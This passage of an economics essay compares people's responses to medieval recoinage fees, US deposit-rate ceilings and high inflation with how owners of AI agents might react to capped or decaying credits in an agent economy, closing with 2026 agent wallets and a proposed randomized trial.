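| England, 1035–1125 | perhaps 1 in 4 | 2–3 years | 9–13% | 0.8–1.2% |
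| Eastern Germany, from about 1140 | 1 in 4 | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Denmark, 1140s–1330s | 1 in 3 | mostly 1 year | 33% | 3.3% |
| Magdeburg | 1 in 4 | 6 months | 44% | 4.7% |

Buried hoards give some idea of how many people paid the recoinage fee. In English hoards from the years when recoinage came every six years, 86.5% of the coins belong to the latest issue. After 1035, when it came every two or three years, the share is 54.3%. In Thuringia, where people faced a 25% fee every year, only 2.4% of hoards contain nothing but the latest type, and more than 80% contain at least three types.

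Shorter intervals probably explain some of the English drop, since savings built up over five years will span more issues. The age of the oldest coins is a better test. In the later hoards, 30.7% of the coins are at least four issues old, so they had been invalid for four to six years or more when somebody buried them. In the earlier hoards, only one coin out of 1,024 had been invalid for six years or longer. People had evidently begun to skip recoinages. Hoards aren't the money people carried for daily spending, and some owners may have meant to melt the silver or spend it abroad, so the figures measure trade less well than they measure saving, which is what balance limits act on.

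The English comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the limit. Old pennies, foreign coins, bulk silver and barter were available both before and after 1035, and the known change was that recoinage became two or three times as frequent. The comparison is weaker on the fee, which could also have changed, because historians infer the English rate from the weights of the coins.

Recoinage ended around 1125 in England and around 1300 in much of Germany, though Brunswick kept it until 1412. Svensson and Westermark conclude that it ended because rulers wanted to spend more. Once the fee is so high that households stop handing in coins, the ruler's only income is what his agents seize, and raising the fee further doesn't increase it. Rulers could raise more by letting coins stay legal and gradually reducing their silver content. In their model, the growing awkwardness of barter as economies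 became more complex doesn't explain the end of recoinage, because it leads people to use coins for more trade, which makes recoinage more profitable.

This result comes from a model, and the evidence on spending is too thin to test it. It also depends on gradual debasement being the more expensive system to run, since otherwise every ruler in the model would have chosen it from the start. People's willingness to evade still mattered, because it limited what a ruler could collect. In the same model, some rulers keep recoinage going even though nobody hands in any coins, and live off the confiscations. So the system's survival for generations doesn't show that people complied.

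An operator's ledger can refuse expired credits outright, whereas a medieval ruler's old coins could still be spent in the next town. But the ruler's men could seize an old coin in the market, and an operator can't seize a stablecoin. With decay of 1% a day, the condition means that owners will stay only if they expect to lose more than 1% a day to penalties or risk by leaving, which an operator would struggle to arrange. It could copy the rule about rents and fines and accept only credits for its own compute. Owners would then return to the exchange window when they needed to buy compute, but they would have no more reason to save in credits.

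### Savers under a ceiling

Regulation Q, which dates from the Banking Act of 1933, capped the interest that US banks could pay on savings. According to Cook, in *Regulation Q and the Behavior of Savings and Small Time Deposits*, the aim was to stop banks from competing so hard for deposits that they made risky loans to cover the cost. In 1966 Congress extended the caps to savings and loan associations and savings banks, which had been losing ground to commercial banks.

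Savers lost no dollars, but they gave up the difference between the ceiling and the market rate. As under decay, the cost grew with the balance and the time it stayed in the account. For decades the difference was zero or close to it, because market rates were below the ceiling. When market rates rose well above the ceiling in 1969 and again in 1973, deposit growth fell sharply as many people withdrew money to buy Treasury bills and other short-term debt themselves. Koch (2014), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, also attributes the frequent outflows from banks in this inflationary era to fixed ceilings.

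Money-market funds, the convenient alternative, had hardly appeared by then. Such a fund pools the cash of many savers, lends it for short periods to governments, banks and large companies, and lets each saver withdraw on any business day. The first opened to the public in 1972, and there were only a couple before 1974, so the ceiling alone must have caused the outflow of 1969. Only people with a good deal of money could take part, because a Treasury bill cost at least $10,000 from that year and most other instruments cost $25,000 or more.

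Interest rates were very high in 1974, and by the end of 1975 there were about 35 money market funds. Cook and Duffield, in *Money Market Mutual Funds*, put their combined assets at just under $4 billion, a figure that barely changed over the next two years. Then rates rose again, and this time money moved into the funds. The table compares the estimated yield on the five largest funds, after expenses, with the 5.25% ceiling on ordinary savings accounts at savings institutions.

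| Period | Fund yield | Gap over savings account | Change in all funds' assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to mid-1977 | 4.1–5.3% | zero or negative | little |
| Late 1977 and early 1978 | 6.0–6.3% | about 1 point | $0.5 billion a month |
| Mid-1978 | 7.3–7.5% | about 2 points | $0.5 billion a month |
| Early 1979 | 9.3–9.6% | about 4 points | over $2 billion a month |

The flow didn't change when the gap doubled from one point to two, but it quadrupled when the gap doubled again to four. A fixed cost of moving money could explain some of this. A saver who counted the trouble of opening an account as a $50 cost would have to move more than $5,000 for a year to gain at a gap of one point, but only more than $1,250 at four points. Most funds required a first investment of between $500 and $5,000, so the wider gap made them worthwhile for many households that could never have bought a Treasury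 bill. People also take time to hear about a new kind of account, and by the time of the early 1979 flow they had had five years to do so.

Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that the funds had grown by more than $100 billion between the end of 1978 and June 1981. For comparison, commercial banks held about $350 billion in savings and small time deposits at the start of 1977, and savings institutions held additional deposits. The penalty for leaving money in deposits was about 4% a year in early 1979, a little below Gesell's charge on banknotes. By mid-1981, when Treasury bills paid around 15%, it was well above that charge. Even the smaller penalty moved money, because savers planned to hold it for a long time and the funds charged nothing to get in or out.

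### How much of it was the ceiling?

Cook and Duffield asked in 1979 whether the funds were a way round the rules or a better product. If they were only a way round the ceilings, their customers should have been small savers with no other way to earn market rates. A survey at the end of 1978 found that institutions held 54% of the shares, mostly through bank trust departments, and the larger of these could buy market debt themselves. Individuals held the other 46%, and in the funds that supplied details their average account was $11,905, enough to buy a Treasury bill. Stockbrokers had also begun to keep clients' money in funds between investments.

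So the ceiling probably accounts for less than half of the money in the funds at that date. Investors put in the rest for the benefits of a large pool, such as lower costs, lending spread across many borrowers and the freedom to withdraw small amounts. Cook and Duffield suggest that cheaper computers may explain the timing, since a money market fund handles far more customer transactions than a stock fund does. Their survey predates the fastest growth, though, when households may have supplied a larger share of the new money.

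Other evidence points to the ceiling. *Depository disintermediation and the equilibrium quantity of money market mutual funds* (1991) found that the number of funds from 1971 to 1984 rose with the gap between market rates and what banks could pay. Savers also moved money for small differences in rates when moving was free. In 1973 banks sold billions of dollars' worth of four-year certificates. When these matured in 1977, savers had to decide where to put the money anyway, and a large amount went to savings institutions, which could pay a quarter of a percentage point more.

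Money that people needed for payments mostly stayed in checking accounts. In the late 1970s, each dollar in a bank checking account changed hands between 128 and 157 times a year, compared with between three and four times for money-market funds, a rate much like that of a savings account. The incentive to leave was greater for checking accounts, which by law paid no interest to most customers, but the funds were awkward to pay from. Most would not honour a cheque for less than $500, and at nearly two-thirds of the funds surveyed, an investor who put money in and took it out again lost a day's income. This fits the leaving condition, under which balances that an owner will soon spend stay put. It offers operators only limited reassurance, because an agent can pay for a single web request in a stablecoin, with no comparable minimum.

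### Whether the money came back

When market rates fell, people who had left banks to buy market debt directly behaved differently from those who had moved into funds. In 1976 and the first half of 1977, short-term deposits at commercial banks grew by as much as $14 billion a quarter because Treasury bills paid less than the ceiling on deposit rates. Those deposits shrank when bills became attractive again, so direct buyers seem to have moved their money in both directions. The funds lost very little over the same period, although they paid up to a full point less than a savings account.

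One possible reason is that a Treasury bill matures after a few months and its owner has to decide again where to put the money, while money in a fund stays there until the owner moves it. Another is that many of the funds' customers had come for the convenience and had no reason to care about the ceiling. An agent that reviews its balances every hour would be more like someone whose bill matures every hour, so inertia might matter less for agents than it did for savers. But an owner who set up a stablecoin wallet and forgot about it would behave like the holder of a fund share.

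The money didn't return when the ceilings ended, either. The Monetary Control Act of 1980 phased them out, partly in response to the funds. According to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025), there were 90 funds in 1980 and 649 in 1990. Likewise, if an operator's limits drive owners to a rival market, that market may no longer depend on the limits by the time the operator drops them.

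The Federal Reserve also tried charging the outside venue. From March to July 1980, it required money market funds to keep an interest-free deposit with it equal to 15% of any increase in their assets. Volcker recalled that managers had shown how easily they could respond by "cloning" their funds. He told the subcommittee that if Congress imposed ceilings on the funds too, it would soon be holding hearings about some newer instrument. He still wanted reserve requirements on fund shares that people used like checking accounts, but Congress decided against them.

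The funds eventually caused the kind of trouble that the 1933 law was meant to prevent. In September 2008 one of them lost money on the debt of Lehman Brothers, a failed investment bank. Investors then withdrew over $400 billion from funds that held private debt, and the Federal Reserve had to lend to stop the damage from spreading. The ceilings had ended long before, and the funds had also grown for other reasons, so Regulation Q deserves only a small part of the blame. But the episode complicates the reply that a limited market has less to lose in a panic, because savers who have moved their money elsewhere can still panic there.

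### Money that loses value by inflation

Inflation erodes the value of money people hold, and at high rates it does so as fast as the steepest proposals for decay. *Responding to the Inflation Tax* (Hu, Komai and Zhang, 2013, preliminary draft) quotes Keynes's description of Moscow in the early 1920s. A grocer who sold a pound of cheese would run to the central market to buy more cheese before his roubles lost their value. People managed with notes worth much less in total than before, "even at the cost of great personal inconvenience".

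The charge alone was enough to make the grocer leave the currency for the only alternative within reach, his own stock in trade. He didn't use foreign money or any other new place to save. Agents with decaying credits and no outside venue might likewise prepay for compute or stock up on data. The value would leave the currency but stay in the market, and the loss would take the form of forced spending.

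People who move their savings into foreign money can be slow to move back. In Peru, prices rose more than seventyfold during 1990, so a banknote kept through the year lost about 99% of its buying power. By 1995 inflation was close to 10% a year, but most of the money in Peruvian banks was still in dollars. A balance that decays by 1% a day loses 97% in a year, nearly as much as the Peruvian banknote, although its holder would know the rate in advance.

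Dollars had been around long before 1990, so convenience can't explain why people moved into them then. Inflation can't fully explain why they stayed, because most of it had gone by 1995, though at 10% it was still well above the American rate. In Uribe's model, the rest comes from habit and the number of users, since dollars get easier to use as more people use them. Another explanation is that people who have lost their savings once may keep dollars in case it happens again, however low inflation is today.

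The two explanations suggest different remedies for an operator. If owners stay away out of fear, the operator could win some of them back by writing a low decay rate into the ledger in a form it can't change. That wouldn't win back sellers who have got used to stablecoins. The evidence from human economies doesn't distinguish the two explanations well. Owners remember earlier decay rates, but agents may not share their fear, since an agent knows about those rates only if its owner tells it or its notes record them.

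### Where agents can go in 2026

In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced Agentic Wallets, which let an agent spend, earn and trade without waiting for its owner's approval each time. The owner can cap the agent's spending per session and the size of each transaction. The wallets use x402, a protocol that Coinbase says has already carried more than 50 million transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reports that in November, Base, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, added wallets through which agents can receive, transfer and spend money. It also mentions a wallet from the exchange Binance whose owners can set spending limits and approve the addresses that an agent may pay.

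The announced controls all restrict spending, not how much an agent may hold. The owner also sets them and can loosen them at will, much as an owner can top up an agent under Cloudflare's design. An owner who finds a limit too tight therefore has no need to change venue. The list of approved addresses could stop an agent from moving money against its owner's wishes, which is the rule-breaking kind of leak. It would not help an operator keep money in a market the owner wants to leave, because the owner will approve the outside address.

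There is no published evidence that owners have moved their agents' business because of balance limits, and there could hardly be any, since no running agent economy is known to have such limits. Coinbase reports 50 million agent transactions, but this is its own count, and it measures how often agents paid, not how much. Those agents also had no capped or decaying account to leave. The growth of these wallets is therefore evidence only about convenience, like the growth of money-market funds after interest-rate ceilings on deposits ended.

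Owners of agents will probably move money out faster than American savers did, because they may already have a way to do so when they meet the limit. Americans met the ceiling before there was a convenient way round it, so the high rates of 1974 produced funds worth only a few billion dollars. An owner who joins a bounded agent economy in 2026 may already have a stablecoin wallet and an agent that knows how to use it, much like a saver in 1979 who only had to open an account or had already opened one. The main reason for doubt is still that the agents in the simulated town were passive, though an owner could tell its agent to move the money.

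An operator could run a trial, which American regulators never did, to separate the effect of the limit from the convenience of a stablecoin wallet. It would connect a wallet for a random half of its owners from the start, then give a random half of each group decaying credits and the rest credits that keep their value. If connected owners moved savings out even when their credits kept their value, the wallet itself would be attracting them. Any additional outflow among owners with decaying credits would be the effect of the limit. After some months the operator could end the decay and measure how much value came back. The trial would miss owners who saw the decay rate in the terms and never joined, so the operator would also have to show newcomers different terms and compare how many signed up.
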